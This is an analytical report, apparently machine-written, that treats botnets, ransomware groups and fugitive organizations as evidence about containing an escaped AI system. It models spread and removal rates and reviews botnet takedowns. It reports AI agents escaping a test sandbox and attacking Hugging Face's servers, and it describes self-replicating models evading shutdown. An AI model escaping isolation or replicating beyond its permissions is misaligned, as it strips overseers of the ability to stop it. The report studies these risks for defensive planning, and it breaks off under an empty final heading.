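# Botnets, ransomware groups and fugitive organizations as evidence about uncontainable AI

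## The comparison and the argument built on it

Some criminal software, criminal businesses and wanted organizations have kept operating for years despite efforts by police, courts and technology companies to remove them. No full precedent exists for an AI system that escapes its developer's control and keeps running on computers it has no permission to use, so writers on artificial intelligence use these cases as a guide. How easily such a system could stay in operation is a separate question from how much more it would need before it could cause a catastrophe. It may be able to keep running and still be far from able to cause one, and a good deal of the disagreement about "uncontainable" AI comes from treating the two questions as one.

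### The warning of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) described a worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices controlled by someone other than their owners. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to keep rising if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

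The worry grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models found an unknown flaw in the system that should have isolated them, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages over an improvised board and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions.

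Security specialists quickly objected. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin (2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*) that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani added, "The more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally." Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show the steps from concept to reality.

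Dhamani's reply is the more useful of the two, because "take over" covers very different outcomes. An AI system would in one sense have taken over part of the internet if it occupied a few million badly protected cameras and nobody managed to clear it out, or if it could shut down a continent's electricity. Only the first would resemble something that already exists. Serious damage also doesn't require control of anything close to the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers.

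### The three kinds of actor

The botnet is the closest of the three to what Amodei described. On 19 March 2026 the US Justice Department, with German and Canadian authorities, acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The figures come from a Chinese explainer of Amodei's warning, 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) (roughly "How frightening is the 'botnet' Amodei talks about?"). The operators rented the devices to other criminals and used them in hundreds of thousands of attacks. One camera can do little, but several hundred thousand sending traffic to the same website can fill its connection until ordinary visitors can't get through, while the cameras' owners pay for the electricity.

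A ransomware group is a criminal business that locks or steals data and demands payment. Many leave the break-ins to affiliates, independent criminals who use the group's tools for a share of the money. In February 2024 an international police operation seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active groups. Within a week LockBit was posting victims' names on a new site.

Fugitive organizations, which existed before computers, are groups that keep operating from hiding or from a safe haven even though the authorities want to arrest their leaders or members. A safe haven is territory whose own authorities will not or cannot arrest them. Bernardo Provenzano, a head of the Sicilian Mafia, had been on the run for 43 years when Italian police caught him in 2006.

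Anyone who uses these actors to forecast the behavior of an escaped AI is treating them as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. For example, a homeowner can estimate how long a new kitchen will take from how long the last twenty kitchens took, rather than from the builder's schedule. The method works well when the past cases resemble the new one and were not selected for their outcome. Both conditions are in doubt here, because an AI system differs from a Mafia boss in obvious ways and the criminals people remember are disproportionately the ones who lasted.

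### The argument in four premises

The reassuring use of the comparison runs as follows, with the fourth premise drawn from the other three.

1. Botnets, ransomware groups and fugitive organizations have persisted for years against determined opponents.
2. An AI system with comparable skills and resources could persist too.
3. Persistence alone has not let these actors cause a catastrophe.
4. So the ability to persist comes well before the ability to cause a catastrophe, and nobody should read "uncontainable" as "catastrophic".

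Persistence here means continuing to operate despite attempts at removal. Catastrophe means mass death, or damage from which a country could not readily recover. By that standard, even the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei warns of might not qualify, depending on what broke and for how long.

The first premise is a matter of record, though containment comes in degrees and so does survival.

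The second depends largely on the word "comparable". A botnet has human operators who repair it after a takedown (an organized attempt by police, courts or companies to disable it), while an AI system on its own would have to repair itself. The best evidence that it might is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which two Anthropic researchers published a month after Amodei's essay. They studied self-replication, in which an AI system installs a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that level by the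 end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, whereas ordinary malware cannot work out an unfamiliar device for itself.

Outside experts disagreed about these results much as they had about the essay. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it reasonable to consider the scenario but warned against treating it as a prediction. Neither comment refutes the second premise, which is only that an AI system *could* persist. Martin's complaint is about the size of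 the threat, and a reader who accepts the four premises can agree with him, because a model running on cheap televisions may be very hard to remove without being a crisis. A more direct challenge to the premise concerns computing power, which Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, described to Sabin as a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had.

Two different explanations fit the third premise. These actors may have been unable to cause a catastrophe, or they may never have wanted to, since a ransomware group lives on payments and victims who have lost everything do not pay. Only the first explanation supports the conclusion about AI. If profit and the fear of attracting attention held the criminals back, an AI system with other aims might not be restrained in the same way, but it might also have no reason to do harm on that scale. *Worries about an AI internet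 takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the OpenAI agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside a badly secured test. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, granted that an AI system might have no clear motive to attack a hospital, but added that people using one for ransom or geopolitical ends would.

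The conclusion makes two claims that need very different amounts of support. One example, a botnet that nobody could remove but that mostly knocked websites offline, is enough to show that "uncontainable" and "catastrophic" mean different things. Software can also cause widespread harm without being uncontainable. In 2024 a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, with no hostile program involved, because so many organizations depended on that firm's software.

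The claim that persistence comes *well before* catastrophe is much harder to establish. The criminal cases show roughly what skills and resources are enough to stay in operation, but they cannot show what a catastrophe would take, since none of them caused one. Amodei assumes the same order as the people who find the comparison reassuring, with a persistent botnet first and then damage that grows as the AI becomes more capable. They disagree about how long the second step takes.

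### The same cases as grounds for alarm

Other writers look at the same history and come away frightened. In its popular form their argument starts from computer viruses. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988 and the ILOVEYOU virus swamped email systems in 2000, and in neither case did it help much to unplug one machine, because copies were already running on others. An AI model is also a set of files, the argument continues, so an advanced AI could no more be unplugged than a virus could. (The files are vastly larger, which is where critics usually begin.)

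A more careful version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, under the title *Can't we just unplug it?* Its author had met officials at Britain's foreign ministry who wanted to know whether people could simply switch off an AI that became too dangerous. The essay names six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- rapidity, when it gains power faster than people can react;
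- imperceptibility, when people fail to notice its power or its harmful ends until too late;
- robustness, when it has no single point of failure;
- dependence, when switching it off would damage other things people value;
- defence, which ranges from weapons to propaganda and legal protection;
- expansionism, when it copies itself or grows.

A system does not need all six. The author singles out the last, growth by copying, because it tends to go unnoticed at first and then become very fast, and because a population of copies can replace members it loses. Computer viruses are one example. The author thinks that once an AI system was copying itself at large, licensing and monitoring computing power would probably come too late.

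But the essay also describes how people respond to expanding systems they cannot stop. They wait for some wildfires to run out of fuel, and they learn to live with endemic diseases and established invasive species. In these cases containment failed and societies carried on, though they suffered harm. This evidence suggests that the alarmed and the reassured readers agree about the first two premises but disagree about the third.

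An alarmed reader can add that an AI system might become more capable as it spreads, whereas past threats stayed more or less what they were. A virus in 2000 did not get cleverer by infecting more computers. According to Geo News, Anthropic's researchers suggested that small replicating models could find ways into more powerful hardware, including processors in data centers. Aguirre described a related route to Ortutay, in which an AI system arranges to run on outside machines and then finds money or hacks more hardware. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. If that is right, the absence of a catastrophe at the moment of escape is little reassurance, because people would have lost their simplest remedy, shutting the system down, while it was still growing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described a similar scenario to Ortutay, in which copies shut down in one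 place reappear in Russia, out of reach. But he thought it completely unrealistic for now because the smartest models need enormous data centers.

### Why the order matters for reaction time

The warning interval is the time from the first detected sign of dangerous behavior in an AI system to the point at which people can no longer contain it. If losing containment is itself the catastrophe, every useful measure has to happen within that interval. If the four premises hold, there is a further period in which the AI is loose but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and people can still clear infected machines, protect power stations and hospitals, or cut off the computing power it needs.

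The same premises also shorten the warning interval. They imply that an AI system needs only the skill of a competent criminal gang to persist, much less than that of a superhuman strategist, so it will reach the required level sooner. Although the conclusion sounds reassuring, the argument should therefore worry a government that plans to wait for a clear warning and then order a shutdown.

How long the further period would last depends on two speeds, the first of which is the rate of spread. Zhou and Freeman think an early replicator may be slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days with no losses, one infected device would become 600,000 after about nineteen doublings, or eight weeks. That is roughly the peak size of Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and similar devices, which infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day. Eight weeks is enough time to respond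 if somebody notices the replicator at the start.

The other speed is that of AI progress. If capabilities improve quickly, even a wide gap in capability between persisting and causing a catastrophe takes little time to cross. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he hoped that a deliberate slowdown might provide an extra year or two. The criminal cases cannot help check that estimate, because no Mafia or botnet ever improved at such a rate.

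Even a detectable sign does not always lead to a prompt warning. In September 2026, investigators linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software library. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September. If the investigators are right, one of the earlier signs was public for two months before the break-in at Hugging Face came to light, and about two more months passed before anyone publicly connected it with AI agents.

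## What it means for something to be uncontainable

The warning interval ends when people can no longer contain an AI system, so estimating the interval's length requires a definition of containment. The standard definitions leave much open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus document, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". What counts as "extremely costly" depends on who bears the burden and how worried they are.

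Small differences in wording also change which events qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier edition of that report, which required "no clear path to regaining control", with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A coding assistant had recently wiped a live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's wording, because regaining control was simple.

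### Effort, time and level

A usable definition has to specify an effort, a level and a length of time. Something is contained if that effort keeps it at or below that level for that long. It is uncontainable, for that level and length of time, if no effort its opponents are able and willing to make would be enough.

The definition has to include what people are willing to do, because the strongest measures against an escaped AI are terrible ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The most severe includes shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent human extinction or something close to it. Shutting down every power station would stop almost any software. So people who call software uncontainable usually mean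 that nobody would be willing to do what containing it would require. That willingness depends on how much harm people expect, so software that is only a nuisance can survive for years.

A study of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, shows how much a verdict of "uncontained" depends on the time period and infection level chosen. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm modeled on Code-Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. They judged each defense by the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, and considered it completely effective if it held that share to 1%. They called the worm well contained below 10%, partially contained from 10% to 90%, and uncontained above 90%. They admitted that these cut-offs were arbitrary and the 24 hours somewhat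 arbitrary.

One of the defenses blocked all traffic from machines on a list of infected addresses. If each new address was blocked within 20 minutes of infection, the worm failed to spread. With any longer delay, it would eventually reach every vulnerable machine. But if the delay was only slightly over 20 minutes, infections were still below 10% after 24 hours. At that delay, whether the defense contained the worm depends on the time period considered.

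The level can refer to the number of copies or to the harm they do, and the two are easily confused. Stix and colleagues placed twelve published scenarios on a graph with one axis for severity and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used each scenario's estimated economic damage as its figure on both axes. They considered severity and persistence nearly equivalent for these twelve scenarios, four of which end in human extinction. They may be right, but a graph drawn this way cannot show a botnet that does little damage but that nobody can remove.

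### Suppression, elimination and eradication

Specialists in infectious disease have argued over similar distinctions for decades, because a health ministry needs to know whether it can ever stop paying for a program. Dowdle (1998), in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, set out the definitions from a workshop held the year before:

- Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level, and the effort has to continue to keep it there. Diarrheal diseases are the example.
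- Elimination reduces new cases to zero in one region, again with continued effort, as with measles.
- Eradication reduces new infections to zero permanently and worldwide, after which nobody needs to do anything more. Smallpox is the example.
- Extinction means that the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory. Dowdle had no example.

"Control" already has another meaning in discussions of AI, so this report uses "suppression" to mean holding something at a low level without removing it entirely. Eradication means removing it so completely that no further effort is needed to keep it away, whereas suppression has to continue indefinitely. Gruetzemacher draws a similar distinction for AI emergencies, in which an escaped system may survive the containment stage as long as it cannot act freely. Responders must then neutralize it before they lift the emergency measures, or they will face the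 same emergency again.

Elimination is an awkward middle category. *How absolute is zero?*, a history of the term in malaria control, quotes a 1982 conference report that called it "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". The software equivalent would be a country that has cleaned every device within its borders while infected devices abroad continue to attack them. The workshop also distinguished eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it. A country can be free of tetanus in newborns while the bacterium remains in the soil. Similarly, computers can stay infected after they have stopped doing anything their owners would notice.

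Somebody has to choose the acceptable level, and the choice is partly political. For leprosy, the usual threshold for declaring it eliminated "as a public health problem" is less than one case per 10,000 people. The Carter Center, a nonprofit that runs disease programs, calls such levels arbitrarily defined, and *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of the difficulties of elimination, describes them as targets set for political reasons. Another group of specialists, whose conclusions the US health agency CDC published, suggested dropping the word "elimination" and wanted anyone who claimed control to state the size of the reduction. Most claims about containing AI would also be better if they stated the size of the reduction.

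Dowdle also listed three conditions for eradicating a disease. There must be an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test that finds the remaining cases, and no animal or other reservoir where the germ can survive without humans. Self-copying software can fail all three, because defenders may have no fix for the devices it uses and no way to recognize it, and stored copies can serve as its reservoir. But Dowdle warned that "not eradicable" reflects the tools of the day and can change with them. Likewise, an AI system that nobody can contain at first may be containable months later.

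### Copies, organizations and lineages

A claim that something survived must also specify what survived. It could be a copy, such as one infected camera, one running AI agent or one wanted person. It could be an organization, which is a set of copies or people that some person or program continuously directs as a whole. Or it could be a lineage, a succession in which each member derives from an earlier one by copying, splitting off or imitation, whether or not anyone is in charge. A family of computer viruses is a lineage, and so is a series of gangs that reuse the same leaked tools.

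Wiping a device removes a copy. Arresting an organization's leaders or cutting their communications can end the organization but leave hundreds of thousands of copies in place. A lineage is usually the hardest to end because it can restart for as long as anyone has the means and a reason. It may stop only when the flaw it exploits disappears or the crime is no longer profitable. The claim that nobody can stop cybercriminals is often true of a lineage, but most of the gangs in it can be stopped.

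It isn't obvious what a copy of an AI consists of. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes agents that would copy only a handful of files containing their identity and would use a model running on a company's servers. Such an agent doesn't need to steal a model or run one itself, but it depends on a supplier that could cut it off, unlike an agent that carries its own model. In the comments, the essay's author expected this dependence to be a strong point of intervention at first, because only a few companies offered models that were good enough.

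Agents of this kind could also alter their files before passing them on. One commenter expected a family of slightly different descendants to fill every available niche. The author was less sure and pointed out that many evolutionary lineages go extinct. If the descendants survive but stop cooperating, they are no longer a single escaped AI. Removing all of them may be very difficult even though none of them controls many machines, and the size of the lineage would then be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

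### Four hard cases

Malware can go on spreading after the organization that ran it has ended. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm six years after defenders had cut it off from its operators. The defenders had contained Conficker if their aim was to stop anyone from giving orders to those machines, but not if their aim was to clean them.

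A gang that reappears under a new name after police shut it down may be the same organization or a successor. If the same people still choose the targets and divide the money, it is the same organization with a new name. If the members scatter and one of them later builds a similar business with the old tools, that business is a successor. Many real cases will fall between the two. The classification affects the statistics, because the same history can be counted as one gang that lasted six years or as three that lasted two years each.

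A fugitive who commits no further crimes has persisted, because the police have failed to make an arrest. But if what matters is the level of crime, the fugitive is fully contained. How reassuring this is depends on why the fugitive is inactive. Someone who has retired needs no further attention, while someone who is lying low because the police are searching is suppressed, and will resume when the search ends. The two can look identical from outside for years. Dormant copies of an AI system present the same difficulty, and Gruetzemacher warns that they could restart once responders relax.

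The last case is an AI model that anyone can download but nobody is running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released", the weights being the trained numbers that make up the model. Nobody can recall the file, but while idle it does not persist in the sense that a botnet does, because persistence means continued operation. The nearest parallel is smallpox, which is eradicated but not extinct because laboratories still hold the virus. Smallpox counts as eradicated because routine measures against infection are no longer necessary, and that depends on the remaining virus staying where it is. A public model file, by contrast, sits on an unknown number of disks, and any of their owners can start it. If the model is dangerous when it runs, the world has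 at best eliminated it for the time being. An irreversible release therefore makes eradication impossible, but it does not make the running system uncontainable.

### A model of spread and removal

Whether defenders end up with suppression or eradication depends on how fast the copies spread and how fast people remove them. In the simplest model, N devices are infected out of K vulnerable ones:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

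The left side, dN/dt, is the change in N per day. On the right, b is the rate of spread, the number of new infections each infected device causes per day while nearly all other devices are still clean, and d is the rate of removal, the fraction of infected devices that defenders clear per day. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable devices not yet infected. As that share shrinks, more of the infection attempts hit devices that already hold a copy, so the spread slows.

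N stops changing when new infections equal removals, which means b(1 − N/K) = d, or N = K(1 − d/b). If b exceeds d, the infection settles at that number. Otherwise no positive N satisfies the equation, and the infection dies out.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 vulnerable devices and the number of infected ones doubles every three days when nothing hinders it, in line with the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman suggest. Then b is 0.693/3, or 0.231 per day, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose also that removal has a half-life of 30 days, meaning that defenders would clear half of the infected devices in that time if no new infections occurred. Then d is 0.693/30, or 0.0231 per day. The ratio d/b is the doubling time divided by the half-life, here 0.1, so the infection settles at 900,000 devices.

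| Removal half-life | d/b | Infected after 60 days, starting from one device | Level at which the infection settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | about 512,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 days | 0.1 | about 203,000 | 900,000 |
| 4 days | 0.75 | 32 | 250,000 |
| 2 days | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

To cut the half-life from 30 days to four, defenders must work seven and a half times as fast, and a quarter of a million devices still stay infected. If they work another third faster, the half-life falls to three days, the same as the doubling time, and at any speed beyond that the infection shrinks to nothing. Only a narrow range of speeds leaves a small, stable infection. To hold it at 10,000 devices, or 1%, defenders would need a half-life about 45 minutes longer than three days. If an infection stays at a low level for years, something outside this model is probably keeping it there.

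The four-day case also shows why the definition has to include a time. The number of infected devices doubles every twelve days, so the defense can appear successful after 60 days, when there are 32, even though there are 125,000 after seven months. Defenders who cannot win at their present speed have still gained several months in which to get faster, and those months may be worth more than the final number of infections suggests.

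Defenders who only just beat the threshold still need a long time to eliminate an infection. In the two-day case, a small infection halves every six days, so 1,000 infected devices take about two months to fall to one. If the defenders stop early, the infection goes back to doubling every three days. *Towards the endgame and beyond* makes the same point using the average number of new cases that each case causes, which corresponds to b/d. Reducing that number to 0.75 is enough for elimination, but elimination then takes twice as long as at 0.5.

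Half-lives of a few days are hard to achieve. Moore and colleagues report that during the Code-Red outbreak, most machines took sixteen days to get the patch for the flaw, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. They therefore gave up on clean-up as an immediate answer to worms and studied ways to block the traffic instead. With the figures in their simulation, a Code-Red-like worm doubles about every 14 minutes, and nobody can clean machines that fast. A replicator that takes days to double is slow enough for removal to matter.

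### What the model leaves out

Both rates are constant in the equation, but in reality they change as both sides learn. A defender who finds a recognizable pattern in a worm's traffic can block every copy at once. This is why Moore and colleagues found that defenders had two hours to react to Code-Red if they filtered by content, but 20 minutes if they blocked individual addresses. Defenders lose that advantage if the worm changes its form with each copy. Asghari and colleagues tried several epidemic models on their six years of data and abandoned them, partly because rates can reasonably be assumed constant over weeks but not over years.

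The equation handles reinfection crudely, treating a cleaned device as immediately vulnerable again and as likely to be infected as any other vulnerable device. The real risk is higher in an office where the machine at the next desk is still infected, and lower where the owner has permanently fixed the flaw. Lasting protection can be very effective. If a replicator looks for victims at random, protecting half of the million devices halves its rate of spread, because half of its otherwise successful attempts now fail. The doubling time rises from three days to six, and the four-day half-life that had left 250,000 devices infected is now enough to end the outbreak.

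Hidden reserves have the opposite effect. Suppose defenders have reached the two-day half-life, but forgotten backups and dormant copies start one new infection a day. The number of infected devices then settles at about nine instead of zero. Nine devices may be harmless, but the defenders have only suppressed the infection and can never stop removing it. For an AI system whose files are public, every disk that holds a copy of them is part of the reserve.

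Chance matters most at the beginning, when there are few copies. If each infection and removal is a random event, then in the four-day case an outbreak that starts from one device dies out by chance three times in four. Moore and colleagues found that outcomes vary widely even after a worm has taken hold. Their simulated worm infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable machines within four hours, but a defender had to plan for 80% to be safe in 95 outbreaks out of 100.

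The most serious omission is probably that networks are uneven. Moore and colleagues simulated filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. Against a worm ten times as aggressive as Code-Red, the filters could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the few routes that remained open. Neglected networks have a similar effect on removal. Suppose that nine-tenths of the million devices are in well-run networks with a removal half-life of two days, fast enough to end the outbreak if it applied everywhere, and the other tenth are in neglected networks with a half-life of 30 days. If the infection passes freely between the two groups, it settles at about 124,000 devices instead of dying out. More than half of those devices are in the well-run networks, because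 the infection keeps spreading back from the neglected ones.

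## How botnets survive attempts to remove them

The model of spread and removal has a single rate of removal, but most operations against botnets leave the devices infected. They cut the devices off from the people who control them, or they put those people in prison. What happens next depends largely on which part of the botnet the operation reached and how easily somebody can replace it.

### What each kind of takedown removes

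A working botnet has four parts:

- the infected devices, which may be office computers, web servers, cameras or television boxes;
- a channel of command, through which the devices receive orders and new software;
- the operators, who write the software, run the channel and repair it after an attack;
- an income, which comes from theft or extortion, or from renting the devices to other criminals.

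Most takedowns start with the channel that operators use to control infected devices. In the simplest design, every infected device contacts one server, which it finds by looking up a domain (a registered internet name). If a court orders the company that manages the domain to hand it over, hundreds of thousands of devices can lose contact with their operators within hours. American authorities used this method in their March 2026 action against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure among the targets, but does not mention cleaning any of the three million infected devices.

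Defenders can also redirect infected devices to a server they control, a technique called sinkholing. The devices keep checking for commands but receive none, while the defenders count them and warn their owners. Sinkholing leaves the malicious program in place, so the operators can regain control of the devices if they find another way to reach them.

Arrests remove the people who would repair a botnet. But arrests work only where police can reach the suspects, and they don't stop a program that spreads without help.

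Cleaning is the only one of these measures that lowers the number of infected devices. It is usually the slowest, because the devices in a large botnet belong to hundreds of thousands of people who don't know they are part of it. It is much easier when there are few machines. In November 2026, American authorities removed Gootloader, a program blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States, from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). The removal was part of a larger operation by Europol and nine countries against the programs that give ransomware gangs access to company networks (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

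Police occasionally try to reduce botnet operators' income too. In the first half of 2026, an operation called PowerOFF targeted more than 75,000 customers of services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from these attacks, reported that attack traffic declined after peaking in April and said the operation may have contributed.

### Networks without a central server

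Some operators responded to seizures by sending orders without a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected computer keeps a list of some of the others and exchanges orders with them directly. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues analyzed twelve such botnets as graphs, with each computer as a point and each list entry as an arrow to a computer it can contact. Removing one point removes only the arrows attached to it, and orders reach the remaining computers by other routes. Some of these botnets still used central servers, for instance to collect stolen data, but shutting those down achieved little because operators could use the peer-to-peer network to direct the computers to new ones.

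Such a botnet is also hard to measure. A defender can ask one infected computer for its list, then ask every computer on that list for its own, and so on. But most infected computers sit behind home routers or firewalls, where an outsider cannot contact them. Rossow and colleagues therefore also planted a fake member in several of the networks and waited for infected computers to contact it. On one day in November 2012, asking for lists turned up 22,351 internet addresses in the larger of two networks run by a botnet called Sality, while the fake member turned up 912,090, about forty times as many.

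Peer-to-peer botnets have a weakness that is difficult to repair. Each infected computer has to accept connections from computers it can't verify, because verifying them reliably would need a central authority, which the operators were trying to avoid. Defenders can therefore join the network and add false entries to the other members' lists of peers until those lists contain only the defenders' machines. The operators can sign their orders cryptographically so that nobody else can issue any, but defenders can still keep those orders from reaching the infected computers.

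By 2012 some botnets had countermeasures. Sality favored contacts that had replied reliably, and a peer-to-peer version of the bank-theft program Zeus automatically blocked defenders who contacted it too aggressively. But Rossow and colleagues found that resilience did not fully explain which botnets lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived, though it was in principle fairly easy to sinkhole. A botnet's age is therefore poor evidence of its strength, since it may have survived only because no one had seriously tried to remove it.

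The Sality botnet survived from 2003 until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike and police in several countries cut it off. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the defenders joined the botnet as ordinary members and, during the checks each infected computer made every 40 minutes, replaced its real contacts with their own machines. The operator could not repair this flaw because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and an improved version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

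The general method had been public for thirteen years. Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the 2013 study, worked on the operation at CrowdStrike and called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). For most of its life, then, Sality was uncontainable only because people weren't willing to make the effort needed to contain it.

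The operation also came very late, when little more than 15,000 infected machines remained. By CyberScoop's count, the botnet had infected more than 11 million over 23 years. The 2012 figure of about a million addresses a day overstates the number of computers, since a home connection's address can change, but not by enough to explain the fall to 15,000. Most of the decline must have happened before the takedown, perhaps as people replaced their old computers. CrowdStrike considers the old network beyond recovery, but the operator remains unidentified and free, and Martin thought it unclear whether the disruption would prevent an attempt to build another.

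A peer-to-peer botnet can outlast its operators. In late 2023 somebody sent out an update designed to dismantle Mozi, a botnet of routers and similar devices. More than two years later, some of its devices were still exchanging messages and infecting others, although nobody maintained the software. Without an operator, Mozi cannot adapt, so every flaw that manufacturers fix reduces the number of devices it can infect.

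### Four takedowns and what they left behind

Four well-known cases had different results because the defenders reached different parts of the botnet. The sizes are rough and not strictly comparable.

| Botnet | Main action against it | Size | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Loss of its command channel, 2009 | More than 5 million computers around the end of 2010 | Copies without an operator, nearly a million of them after six years |
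| Gameover Zeus | Takeover of its peer-to-peer network, June 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Copies that no longer received orders, for a time |
| Emotet | Seizure of its servers in January 2021, followed by cleaning | 1.6 million computers infected from April 2020 to January 2021 | The organization, active again that November |
| Mirai | Conviction of its authors, 2017 | About 600,000 devices in 2016 | The lineage, with new botnets still appearing in 2026 |

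Conficker was a hard botnet to cut off from its operators. Every day each infected computer tried to contact 250 new domains, whose names it calculated from a formula. The operators needed to register only one of these domains to send orders, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day. Asghari and colleagues recount that a working group of companies and researchers mostly managed this from early 2009, but made small errors twice that March, which the operators used to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 domains a day. The working group kept up with the new version too, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

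The worm kept spreading after defenders began blocking the domains, and the number of infected computers peaked only in the last weeks of 2010, almost two years later. It then fell by 37% a year in the median country and by between 23% and a little over 50% in others. At the median rate, the number halves about every year and a half. Five million infected computers at the end of 2010 would therefore have fallen to just under 900,000 by September 2014, close to the number that Asghari and colleagues found.

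Clean-up at Conficker's rate would be far too slow to stop a replicator that doubles every few days. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the speed of clean-up. They suspected that some internet providers saw little reason to pay for removing a botnet that no longer took orders. Providers would presumably try harder against an AI system that was doing damage, but nobody has measured how much faster they could remove it.

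The takedown of Gameover Zeus succeeded, although it looked inconclusive at first. Defenders broke the botnet's peer-to-peer network by manipulating its lists of contacts, as they later did with Sality, and American prosecutors charged its alleged leader, who stayed out of reach in Russia. Within weeks, criminals tried a version without the peer-to-peer network. Almost 1.9 million addresses contacted the defenders' servers during six weeks at the end of 2014, and a year after the takedown Asghari and colleagues still saw "more a tug of war between attackers and defenders" than a definitive takedown. But the operators never recovered the original botnet. The alleged leader lost the organization while he was still free, so an arrest isn't always necessary.

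The operation against Emotet, which spread through email and sold access to infected computers, was more thorough, but its effect didn't last as long. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, and in April German police distributed an update that removed the program from the computers that were still infected. In November, computers in another botnet, TrickBot, started installing a new version of Emotet. The operators could start again without any device from the old network because they still had the software, the skills and business partners who could supply infected computers.

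Takedowns over the past decade have ended many individual Mirai botnets, but new ones keep appearing because the program's code is public. Its creators published the code in September 2016, while the original botnet was still causing havoc, so others could go on adapting it after three men pleaded guilty the following year. In August 2026, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) described a server holding Moobot's source code and records of its ongoing attacks. Moobot is a descendant of Mirai that American authorities had disrupted under a court order in 2024. The same month, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported another botnet built on Mirai's framework, which relays traffic through its victims' devices.

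### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

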